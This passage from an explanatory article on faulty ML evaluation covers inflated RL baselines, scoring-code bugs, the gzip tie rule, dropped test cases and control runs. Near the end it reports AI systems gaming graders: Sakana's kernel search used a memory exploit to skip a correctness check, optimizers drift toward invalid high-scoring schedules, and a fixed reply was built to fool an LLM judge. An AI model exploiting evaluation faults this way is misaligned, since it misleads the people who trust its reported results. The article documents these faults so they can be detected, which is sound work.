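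Chandak, Goel and Prabhu then examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. They argued that most had understated their baselines, and that some trained models scored below their untrained versions when those were measured correctly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used the 64.3% baseline from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. The table shows the gains recalculated with that figure in place of 49.4%.

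| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two harnesses, and a commenter on the critique objected to this. A better harness might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and the original gains would then still hold. The commenter wanted both models run on the same harness, and found 49% believable because Alibaba had reported 55.4% for the base model.

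The critics replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had also measured about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that it would be better to run everything on one harness, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers they had criticized had not released their trained models. Their main point was that if better settings alone raise the score, it is unclear whether training has improved reasoning. The commenter accepted this and suggested that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker criticism than saying the conclusions were wrong.

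### What the prompt explains

Shao and colleagues had already run part of the missing test. They gave the untrained model five different prompts on their own harness:

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers the grader could parse |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from another project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
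| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The *Sober Look* prompt raised the score by 12.2 points, so it accounts for most of the 15-point gap between the two published baselines. Parse failures are only part of the reason, since the "Math Problem:" prompt scored higher than the default even though it produced fewer parsable answers.

The strangest result is in the last row, where *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a paragraph of lorem ipsum in the prompt added 19.4 points without any training. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect, so selection may have helped a little. But on 500 questions, the best of 20 equally good prompts would gain only about 4 points by chance, so luck can't explain a gain of 19 points.

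Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt. Its final scores with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts were similar, although its starting scores had differed by as much as 14 points. This counts against the commenter's suggestion of a flat bonus for every model. A better prompt mainly raises the starting score, so the measured gain depends on which prompt the baseline gets. If random rewards lead to about 71% whatever the prompt, they add 21 points to the default baseline but only about 8 to the SimpleRL-Zoo baseline.

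### Why random rewards can change a model at all

The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are coin flips, *A*<sub>i</sub> averages zero for every answer, so the updates should cancel out over time.

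Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a safeguard that stops GRPO from rewarding a token further once its probability has risen by more than 20% in one round. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never restricts it. Training therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do.

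Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code, which it cannot run, and then guess the output. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were 60.9% accurate, against 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) If both accuracies had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, an increase of roughly half the reported gain.

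Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the drift has no reliable direction. With random rewards, GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. Two algorithms without such shortcuts left its performance flat.

### The memorization explanation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published in 2025, after the Qwen model's release, neither model completed any of the problems.

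This is strong evidence that the problems were in the training data. To test whether that explains the gain from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers severely damaged performance.

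But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with many decimal places, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers when using correct rewards. A habit that helps with school algebra might not help with these calculations, even if the model had memorized nothing. Shao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion as Wu's but have the same ambiguity. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, and most of the gains from bad rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

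Wu and colleagues also support the critics' objection to the baseline. The untrained model scored much higher without a chat template than with one, and the trained models mostly just matched that higher score.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. In their runs, the model often improved when they switched clipping off, and they calculate that the effect of clipping is at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary random updates. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Random rewards without clipping raised the MATH-500 score of a distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed.

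That starting score looks low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a distilled model less than a fifth the size, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues capped the Llama model's answers at 8,192 tokens in a companion run, so cut-off answers may have lowered its baseline score. They also describe its base and teacher models as contaminated with MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

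Their alternative theory is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. They define the damage as the push towards correct answers that a perfect reward would have given, minus the push that the random one gives. They show that if *c* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, the average damage is *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*. For 16 answers, that is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards give an average push of zero in both cases, so the damage shrinks only because the perfect reward's push does. The theory may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

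### What stands after the 2026 version

Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. The new abstract still reports the 21.4-point gain, makes clipping the main explanation, and adds that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The first version put more weight on useful reasoning that training brings to the surface. The 2026 ICML summary recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with bad rewards for comparison.

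The score did rise under the stated conditions, and Wu and colleagues also saw random rewards raise it with the same setup. The rise doesn't look like test-set tuning, because Shao and colleagues reported a smoothed score at the end of training rather than the best score along the way. But the 21.4-point gain is measured from one poor prompt. Dummy text accounts for 19.4 of those points, and the remaining 2 are within the margin of error for 500 questions.

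The cause is still unresolved. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall, which supports memorization as the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the effect also depends on the training prompts. With general conversations as prompts instead of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math barely improved on MATH and got worse on another competition set. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), there is also still debate about the wider question of whether reinforcement learning with correct rewards teaches new reasoning or brings out what a model can already do.

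*A Sober Look* found that correct rewards produced real gains of 12 to 15 points on a single harness. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points. That difference is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the headline 29.1, but it is rough, because Oertell and colleagues' results suggest that another seed could have moved the random run several points in either direction.

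## Faults in the code that computes the score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored low at the start of the random-rewards experiments partly because the grader could not parse about a fifth of its answers. Scoring code can also count wrong answers as right or leave the hardest cases out of the average, usually without any error message.

### One answer's way through a harness

Suppose a benchmark asks for the area of an equilateral triangle with sides of length √3. The right answer is 3√3/4. The harness sends the question to the model, captures the reply, extracts the final answer, grades it against a key, and averages the grade with those for the other questions. It then records the average under the name of the model or method.

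*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report about Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The model scored 61.5% on the general-knowledge benchmark TriviaQA when one program ran it and 7.0% when another did, because the two programs handled tokens and text generation in incompatible ways. A team that ran its baseline with the second program and its own model with the first could have reported a gain of 54.5 points even if its model was no better than the baseline.

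Code that extracts a model's final answer can fail when the answer contains nested braces. In LaTeX, for example, a boxed answer of 3√3/4 is written `\boxed{\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}}`. Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that a search pattern built for a fixed depth of braces finds nothing in such an answer. The same pattern would read a whole number correctly, so a quick test on easy questions would not expose the fault.

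Unreadable answers also lower some methods' scores more than others. Mirzaei compared several ways of improving small models' reasoning and capped every reply at 1,024 tokens. On MATH-500, the cap cut off many long solutions before the final answer. Methods that write a single solution lost at least 10% of their answers, and one lost 16%. Methods that write several solutions and combine them lost well under 1%, because only some of the solutions have to finish. When Mirzaei repeated the comparison on only the questions that every method had answered, the estimated differences between methods changed by up to 5.2 points.

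A grader can also read the answer correctly and then apply the wrong formula. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a widely used library by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its function for intersection over union (IoU) was supposed to measure how well the area a model marks in an image matches the true area:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of pixels the model marked correctly, *FP* the number it marked wrongly, and *FN* the number it missed. One function for computing IoU left out *FP*, so it computed recall instead. If a tumour covers 5% of a scan and a model marks the whole scan as tumour, its IoU is 5% but its recall is 100%. The function's scores looked plausible, and the error went unnoticed until a user compared them with those from another implementation.

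### Two guesses instead of one

In 2023 Zhiying Jiang and colleagues published a text classifier built on gzip, a file-compression program. It had no trained parameters, yet it seemed to beat BERT, a neural language model, on several datasets.

The classifier works because compression programs save space on repeated patterns, so two texts on the same subject compress better together than two on different subjects. In *gzip+kNN*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, a sentence about a tiny flying robot and a sentence about a swimming medal each compress to 72 bytes. When each is joined to another sentence about a flying microrobot, the first pair compresses to 122 bytes and the second to 130. The classifier turns these lengths into distances, finds the two training texts closest to a test text, and predicts the label they share.

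When the two neighbours had different labels, the published scores counted the tie as correct if either label was right. Ken Schutte, who had tried to reproduce the results, pointed out that this amounts to top-2 accuracy. The classifier gets two guesses, and the grader keeps the better one by checking the answer key, which isn't available in real use. BERT was compared on the basis of only one guess.

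The published rule counts a prediction as correct if at least one of the two neighbours has the right label, which inflates the accuracy of even a useless classifier. If two classes are equally common and the neighbours are random, the rule gives an accuracy of 75%, whereas breaking ties with a coin flip gives 50%.

In general, let *u* be the share of test texts for which both neighbours have the right label, and *t* the share for which exactly one does. Then

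$$\text{published accuracy} = u + t, \qquad \text{accuracy with coin flips} = u + \frac{t}{2}$$

The false gain is *t*/2. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores with random tie-breaking and also using only the nearest neighbour, which leaves no ties to break. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | gzip, either label counts | gzip, ties broken at random | gzip, nearest neighbour only | BERT |
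|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (English) | 68.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 86.8 |
| Average of seven datasets | 82.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 88.1 |

On 20 Newsgroups the false gain is 12.2 points, so *t* must be 24.4%. Under the published rule, gzip beats BERT on three of the seven datasets. With either correction it beats BERT on none, although it comes within a point of BERT on Kinyarwanda.

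The average leaves out an eighth dataset, Filipino posts about dengue fever, because its training and test sets appeared to be identical, presumably through a fault in loading the data. Gzip scored 99.8% on this dataset under the published rule. Because the second neighbour often had a different label, random tie-breaking lowered the score to 85.1%, which looks unremarkable. Using only the nearest neighbour, gzip scored 99.9%, which reveals the duplication, since the closest text to each test text was its own copy.

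*gzip+kNN* replies that the code had no bug, since the paper's appendix documented the tie rule and the published figures were an upper bound that assumed every tie broke the right way. It adds that random tie-breaking would have required many more runs to give stable averages, and that the paper applied the same rule to the other nearest-neighbour methods it tested. It also disputes the name "top-2 accuracy", because if a sports text had three neighbours labelled technology, technology and sports, the code would predict technology and count the text as wrong, even though one of the three labels was right.

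That shows the code doesn't compute top-*k* accuracy in general. But the author acknowledged that the two give identical results with two neighbours, the number the paper mostly used. The author also agreed that it was unfair to compare gzip's upper bound with other methods' ordinary scores, and that leaving out the random-tie results was a mistake. The comparison is unfair even if the scoring rule is documented, though documentation lets a careful reader find the problem.

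The author still maintains that gzip does well when there are only a few labelled examples. With five labelled examples per class and random tie-breaking, gzip beat every other method in the paper on four datasets, including Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. In Opitz's runs, gzip also beat BERT on Kinyarwanda (26.6% against 24.0%) but did much worse on Kirundi (27.7% against 38.6%). A classifier that counts words and learns a weight for each one did better than both, scoring 46.1% on Kinyarwanda and 59.6% on Kirundi. On the full datasets, this classifier averaged 87.8%, almost the same as BERT, so the original comparison also lacked a strong simple baseline.

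### Cases missing from the average

Some scoring code averages over only part of the test, like the script in the house-price example that skipped 150 houses. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and repeatedly improve programs, and had to repair several of the public evaluators that scored those programs. One evaluator, PRISM, tests programs that assign work to GPUs. It skipped any test case on which a program crashed or ran out of time, and averaged the rest.

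Skipping the cases on which a program crashes can inflate its score. Suppose one program averages 30 points on the easy four-fifths of the cases and 10 on the hard fifth, for an overall score of 26. Another does equally well on the easy cases but crashes on all the hard ones. It scores 24 if crashes count as zero, but 30 if the evaluator skips them, which makes it look 15% better than the first program. When a share *s* of the cases is skipped, the false gain is *s* times the difference between the average scores on the easy cases and the missing ones. The gain is large only if the missing cases are much harder, which they often are because hard cases cause most crashes.

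Qu and colleagues now assign every failed case a penalty of one million, the worst possible imbalance. They report no sign that the bug had inflated earlier records. Their system and its three competitors all reached the previous best PRISM score of 26.26.

Another evaluator in the same collection tests how evenly a program spreads the parts of a large neural network, called experts, over processors. It skipped any expert that the program had not placed, so a program could appear to balance the load well by dropping the experts that were hardest to place. The corrected version assigns a dropped expert's whole load to one processor.

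Mirzaei nearly made the same mistake, though the scoring code didn't skip anything. In one of the methods, Best-of-N, the model writes eight solutions and then picks the best from a prompt containing all eight. The server allowed 4,096 tokens per request, so it rejected the prompt when the solutions were long. This caused 151 requests to fail, mostly on hard problems. For the smallest model on MATH-500, only 78 of the 150 questions had results. Ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 67.9% on those 78 and 47.3% on all 150, so the 78 were about 20 points easier than the full set. Mirzaei raised the limit and reran the missing questions.

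Forecasting code often loses test cases for a more trivial reason. Programs process the cases in batches, and the code for Informer, one of the baselines in the Dish-TS comparison, discards the last batch if it isn't full. Many later projects inherited this code, according to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026). When models forecast 96 hours ahead on ETTh1, a common dataset of electricity transformer readings, the test set has 2,785 windows. The code drops 225 of them, about 8%, with a batch size of 512, one with a batch size of 32, and 737 with a batch size of 1,024. The score therefore depends on the batch size, which should affect only speed and memory.

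If the windows are in date order, dropping the last batch removes the latest ones, which tend to be the hardest when the series drifts. Suppose a model's MSE is 0.40 on the first 2,560 windows and 0.60 on the last 225. The correct average is 0.416, but without the last batch it is 0.40, a false improvement of 4%. That is small compared with the false gain from a leak, but it is enough to change a close ranking.

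Keeping the last batch only partly fixes the problem. If the code averages the six batch scores equally, that batch's 225 windows get a sixth of the weight, and the MSE comes out too high, at 0.433. *XCTFormer* (2026) describes the usual solution of weighting each batch by its size.

The bug is well known, but in September 2026 five of the forecasting projects that *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* audited still dropped the last batch by default. One of them, xPatch, does so deliberately to keep its results comparable with published baselines, and points readers to separate results without the fault. Comparing its default results with a corrected table reintroduces the error.

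### Dividing by the wrong total

An average can have the wrong denominator even when it includes every case. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) lists six defects in one project's scoring code, three of which were wrong denominators. The project tests AI agents that answer business questions from a database. For about half the questions, the agent should ask for clarification or decline to answer.

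One metric, the false success rate, is the share of returned answers that are wrong. The code at first divided by all tasks instead, including those for which the agent had returned nothing. Lee fixed this before the final test, but the final results show how much it would have mattered:

| | Wrong answers | Answers returned | Correct rate | Rate over all 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's agent | 13 | 37 | 35% | 16% |
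| Larger baseline model | 49 | 65 | 75% | 61% |

The agent's rate is a little over 50% lower than the baseline's with the correct denominator, but would have been almost 75% lower with the wrong one. The error favours whichever system answers less often, and Lee's agent was designed to be cautious.

The second defect was that the code calculated the cost per correct answer by dividing the total cost by the number of correct answers and correct refusals combined. On the final test, Lee's agent gave 24 correct answers and correctly refused to answer 19 other tasks, so the code would have divided by 43 instead of 24. The third defect affected a measure of how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. The code averaged this measure over all tasks instead of only those where the agent returned an answer.

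Lee notes that each of these was a plausible reading of a vaguely named metric. A reviewer who saw only the code might have approved it, because it did compute one version of a false success rate. The project now states the denominator in each metric's definition.

### Results stored under the wrong label

An error in the last step, recording, can make a score wrong even when every earlier step worked. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes a harness for comparing AI agents on machine learning research tasks, with two main parts written in different programming languages. One part checked whether a script had worked, but a default setting in the other hid the result, and the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of the individual parts and of the whole system passed, and the output looked normal. The two developers found the mismatch only through a forensic search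 of the database.

If 30% of scripts fail, such a fault raises the reported success rate from 70% to 100%, which might at least arouse suspicion. Mirzaei describes a recording fault that produced no suspicious-looking numbers.

Mirzaei's analysis code chose how to score each stored record based on its format. If the record contained a list of solutions, the code took the most common final answer. That was right for a method in which several copies of a model debate and then vote. But the code did the same for Best-of-N, which also stores a list but is supposed to let the model choose a solution. It ignored the model's choice, scored the majority answer instead, and labeled the result Best-of-N.

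| Model size and benchmark | Majority vote, recorded as Best-of-N | The model's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 58.0% | 46.7% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 69.3% | 52.0% |

The fault made Best-of-N appear to do about as well as a majority vote with the same number of tokens. When scored correctly, it did worse in all four settings, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The fault therefore hid the study's clearest finding, that small models are bad at picking their own best answer.

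Nothing in the results looked wrong. Mirzaei found the fault after calculating the accuracy of the model's choices for another purpose and noticing that the main table matched the majority vote to the decimal place. The corrected paper still gives Best-of-N's score as 58.0% in an appendix about the failed requests.

### How often harnesses get the score wrong

Zhao and colleagues published the broadest survey of such software in May 2026. They collected the issues that users and developers had reported for 57 open-source harnesses, each with at least 500 stars on GitHub. They classified a sample by hand and the rest with a language model, and kept the 16,560 issues that were relevant.

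Scoring errors, in which the code runs but computes the wrong result, made up 8.3% of these issues, or roughly 1,370. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17.2%) were all more common. Among issues in the part of the harness that computes scores, scoring errors were the largest group, at 25.9%.

The 8.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many published scores are wrong. It probably understates how common scoring errors are relative to other problems, because users notice a missing feature at once but don't notice a wrong score until they have a reason to doubt it. In one case, a harness gave a Llama model scores near 1.0 on a set of summarization tasks. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a score near 1 would mean the model had reproduced the references almost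 word for word. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published results.

Another fault affected BBQ, a test of social bias. Many of its questions give too little information for an answer, and the right response is to say so instead of relying on a stereotype. One harness identified these "unknown" answers by fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the test on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers without an error message. Running the code again would have given the same wrong result, because it would have applied the same assumptions.

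Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) could quantify the uncertainty in a score, which would help users recognize gains that are due to luck. Five (8.8%) could raise an alert when a score fell between runs, but such an alert would miss a fault that inflates scores. Zhao and colleagues did not count alerts for suspiciously large gains, such as Bing's "too good to be true" alert.

### When the system is optimized against the score

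In all these cases, the system triggered the fault by accident. The gzip classifier produced ties because some texts were ambiguous, and the answer to a BBQ question did not depend on how the harness stored its list. The false gain was therefore limited by how often ordinary outputs triggered the fault.

That limit disappears when people use the score to improve the system. An automated search generates many candidate programs, scores them, and builds new candidates from the best. If a fraction *q* of the candidates triggers a fault that gives a very high score, the chance that at least one of *N* independent candidates does so is

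$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If *q*, the chance that a program triggers the fault, is one in a thousand, a team that tests a single program will almost certainly not see it. A search that tests 5,000 programs has a 99.3% chance of finding it. The search will then keep that candidate as the best so far and build on it, so most later candidates may trigger the same fault. The search also discards candidates whose scores are lowered by a fault, so those faults disappear from the results. Reinforcement learning against a faulty score has a similar effect.

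None of this requires the system to intend to cheat, or even to see the scoring code. In CORAL, the agents could not read or change the grader. That rules out direct tampering, but an agent can still discover a fault by trying things and watching the score. One of the evaluators that Qu and colleagues repaired scored schedules for database transactions with the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + \text{total time}}$$

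The original code applied this formula even to schedules that broke the rules about which transactions must come first. CORAL's best valid schedule had a total time of 218 and scored 4,566. An invalid schedule with a total time of 100 would have scored 9,901. A search for higher scores would have moved towards invalid schedules, because breaking the rules is an easy way to shorten the total time. Qu and colleagues changed the code to give invalid schedules a score of zero.

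In 2026, researchers obtained near-perfect scores on several major benchmarks for AI agents without solving the tasks.

The best-known false claim of this kind came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels and then improves them by repeated search. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The company promised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The paper *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

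The claim about triangular matrices was implausible on simple arithmetic. Skipping the zeros saves about five-sixths of the multiplications, which would make the operation roughly six times faster, so most of the claimed speedup needed another explanation. (A comparison with the most work the hardware can do per second would also have been a useful check.)

Sakana had published about 30,000 of its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Soon after the announcement, a user on X tested the triangular-matrix kernel, which was supposed to be about 150 times faster than PyTorch. It was three times slower, so the claim was off by a factor of about 450. A researcher at OpenAI pointed out a bug in the code and added that two of Sakana's own benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have made the company question them.

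The fault was in the harness's correctness check, which computed the right result with PyTorch, ran the new kernel, and compared the two outputs. The memory that had held the right result could become free before the new kernel ran, and the GPU software could then assign it to the kernel's output. A kernel that wrote little or nothing there would appear to return the right answer, and it would be very fast because it had skipped the work. Overwriting the memory with meaningless values before each run would have exposed this.

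Sakana acknowledged that its system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, strengthened the harness and promised to revise the paper.

The median speedup of 1.34 is more believable than the record speedups, because a few extreme values barely change a median. But the same harness produced it, and Sakana did not say that the exploits affected only a few kernels, so the ordinary-looking speedups needed remeasuring too.

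## Control runs whose correct result is known in advance

Sakana's harness accepted GPU programs that had skipped the work. An engineer could have looked for that fault by submitting an empty program, which should always fail. This would have been a control run, a pipeline run whose correct result the team knows in advance. If a control run gives the wrong result, the pipeline is at fault, however good the team's own system is.

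A control must go through the same steps as the real result. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an invented brain-scanning experiment. Each of its four runs has one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the effect of order should cancel out. The brain responds identically to A and B, but the measurement is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second trial.

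A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth is always wrong, when it should be right half the time. A score this far below chance is as much a warning as one far above it. If A came first in the held-out run, B came first in two of the three training runs, so A averages 16.7 in training and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that high readings mean A, but the held-out run has the opposite pattern. If the researcher also had reaction times that depended only on trial order, a standard t-test would find no difference between the average times for A and B, which would seem to rule out an effect of order. Running the same classifier on the reaction times would expose the problem, because it would score 0% again.

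### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control randomly reassigns the labels among the cases and reruns the pipeline. The inputs no longer predict the labels, so the score should fall to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. A higher score means that information about the shuffled labels is reaching the model or that the scoring code inflates results.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with 60 random labels and 10,000 columns of noise. Choosing columns using all the data gives 93.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% when they are chosen inside each round of cross-validation. Shuffling the labels exposes this fault only if it is done before the columns are chosen. A team that picks columns with the true labels and shuffles afterwards will score near chance and miss the fault.

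Shuffling the labels first also exposes oversampling done before the split, because each synthetic case then blends cases that share a shuffled label. It would also have exposed the gzip classifier's tie rule, because with that rule the classifier scores well above chance even on shuffled labels.

If software chose the model's settings, it should choose them again in every shuffled run. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports that repeating this selection on a depression dataset raised the average shuffled score by 0.044. Keeping the original settings would have made the baseline too low. Choices that people made by looking at test scores are harder to repeat.

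One shuffle is not enough on a small dataset. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), 100 shuffles of one Alzheimer's dataset gave an average score of 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114, so a single shuffle could easily have scored 0.62 by chance.

Shuffling the labels does not expose an input that encodes the true label. In the house-price example, the purchase tax still matches the original price after the shuffle, but the label is now another house's price. The tax column no longer predicts the label, so the score falls to chance, as it would in a sound pipeline.

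Shuffling the labels can show that a score depends on them, but it can't distinguish a real signal from a leak, because the score depends on the labels in both cases. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) demonstrates this with gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. A careful pipeline predicted three-year survival with an AUC of 0.610, and a leaky one, whose inputs included a noisy copy of the outcome, reached 0.810. (The leaking inputs account for 0.093 of the difference, and a looser split and a different choice of genes account for the rest.) With shuffled labels, both pipelines' scores centred near 0.5. Both real scores had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

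Some software saves time by shuffling the labels after the predictions are made, without retraining the model. The resulting scores centre on 0.5 whatever the pipeline did, so this version of the test can't expose even a bad choice of columns.

Korkmaz therefore adds a scan for inputs that track the outcome too closely. The noisy copy scored 0.54 on this scan, well below the warning threshold of 0.9. A joint scan of all the inputs separated the two pipelines, but it also flagged clean data in simulations with a real signal.

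Random values used as a control can also carry a signal. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) tests software that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. Its planned control replaced the learned weights with random ones, giving each line the largest of several random numbers, one for each feature linked to that line. The largest of *k* random numbers between 0 and 1 averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so lines with more features got higher weights on average. The correlation between a line's weight and its number of features was 0.97. The study kept this control and added a second one that shuffles the learned weights.

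### Constant answers and missing questions

A system that always gives the same answer should be right as often as that answer is correct in the test set. In the telephone dataset, where 26.5% of customers left, always predicting "stays" should be 73.5% accurate. If the data were oversampled before the split, the accuracy would be 50%, which shows that the test set has changed. In the electricity example, always forecasting the mean gives an error of about 1 on the normalized scale. That would appear to beat the baseline's raw error of 380 by 99.7%, so the two errors can't be in the same units.

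Giving the same answer to every prompt can also expose a bad grader. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a fixed reply, unrelated to any instruction, that won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two replies. That reply was designed to attack the grader, and a bland fixed reply might have lost, as it should.

A related control removes the question and keeps everything else. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question:

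| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong options written by a language model, and these seem easier to tell from the right ones. Some of the 41% is luck. If the model identified the right answer to a share *w* of the questions and guessed the rest, then *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.41, so *w* is about 34%. Training on similar questions could therefore raise the score without teaching the model anything about the subject, though the result doesn't show that a model uses clues in the options when it can read the question.

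For questions about images, the control removes the image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. Guessing accounts for part of that, since a model that scores 60% with images and 25% by guessing among four options keeps 42% of its accuracy. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark's public questions, and it beat all the leading models and the average radiologist on the held-out questions.

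*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shows how a model can score well without seeing the images. Three models given no images answered 0 to every question in one task and 3 to every question in another. They scored 51% on the first task and 43% on the second because those answers were common in the answer key.

The wording of a control can change its result. A model scored much lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Missing replies can also make a benchmark look sounder than it is. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of questions without an image.

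The correct result of a control run can differ from chance. *MMPB* (2025) predicted blind scores of 0%, 100% and 50% for three kinds of question, and six models came close to all of them. On a sound benchmark of visual reasoning, a model should score far lower when the images and videos are removed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without, and most of the 6.6% came from lucky answers to two-way questions.

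### An agent that does nothing

An agent that takes no action should score zero if every task requires one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests. An agent that sent only empty replies completed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

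Some of those tasks involve a request that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged booking, which an idle agent also produces. The benchmark can keep such tasks, but readers need to know the idle agent's score to interpret other agents' scores. On τ-bench's retail tasks, an idle agent passes only 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). On the newer benchmark in *MultiVerse* (2026), it passes none of the 397 tasks.

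Sometimes the scoring code is at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that opened a file it was supposed to summarize and then stopped. The harness marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

### Reference solutions and deliberately broken ones

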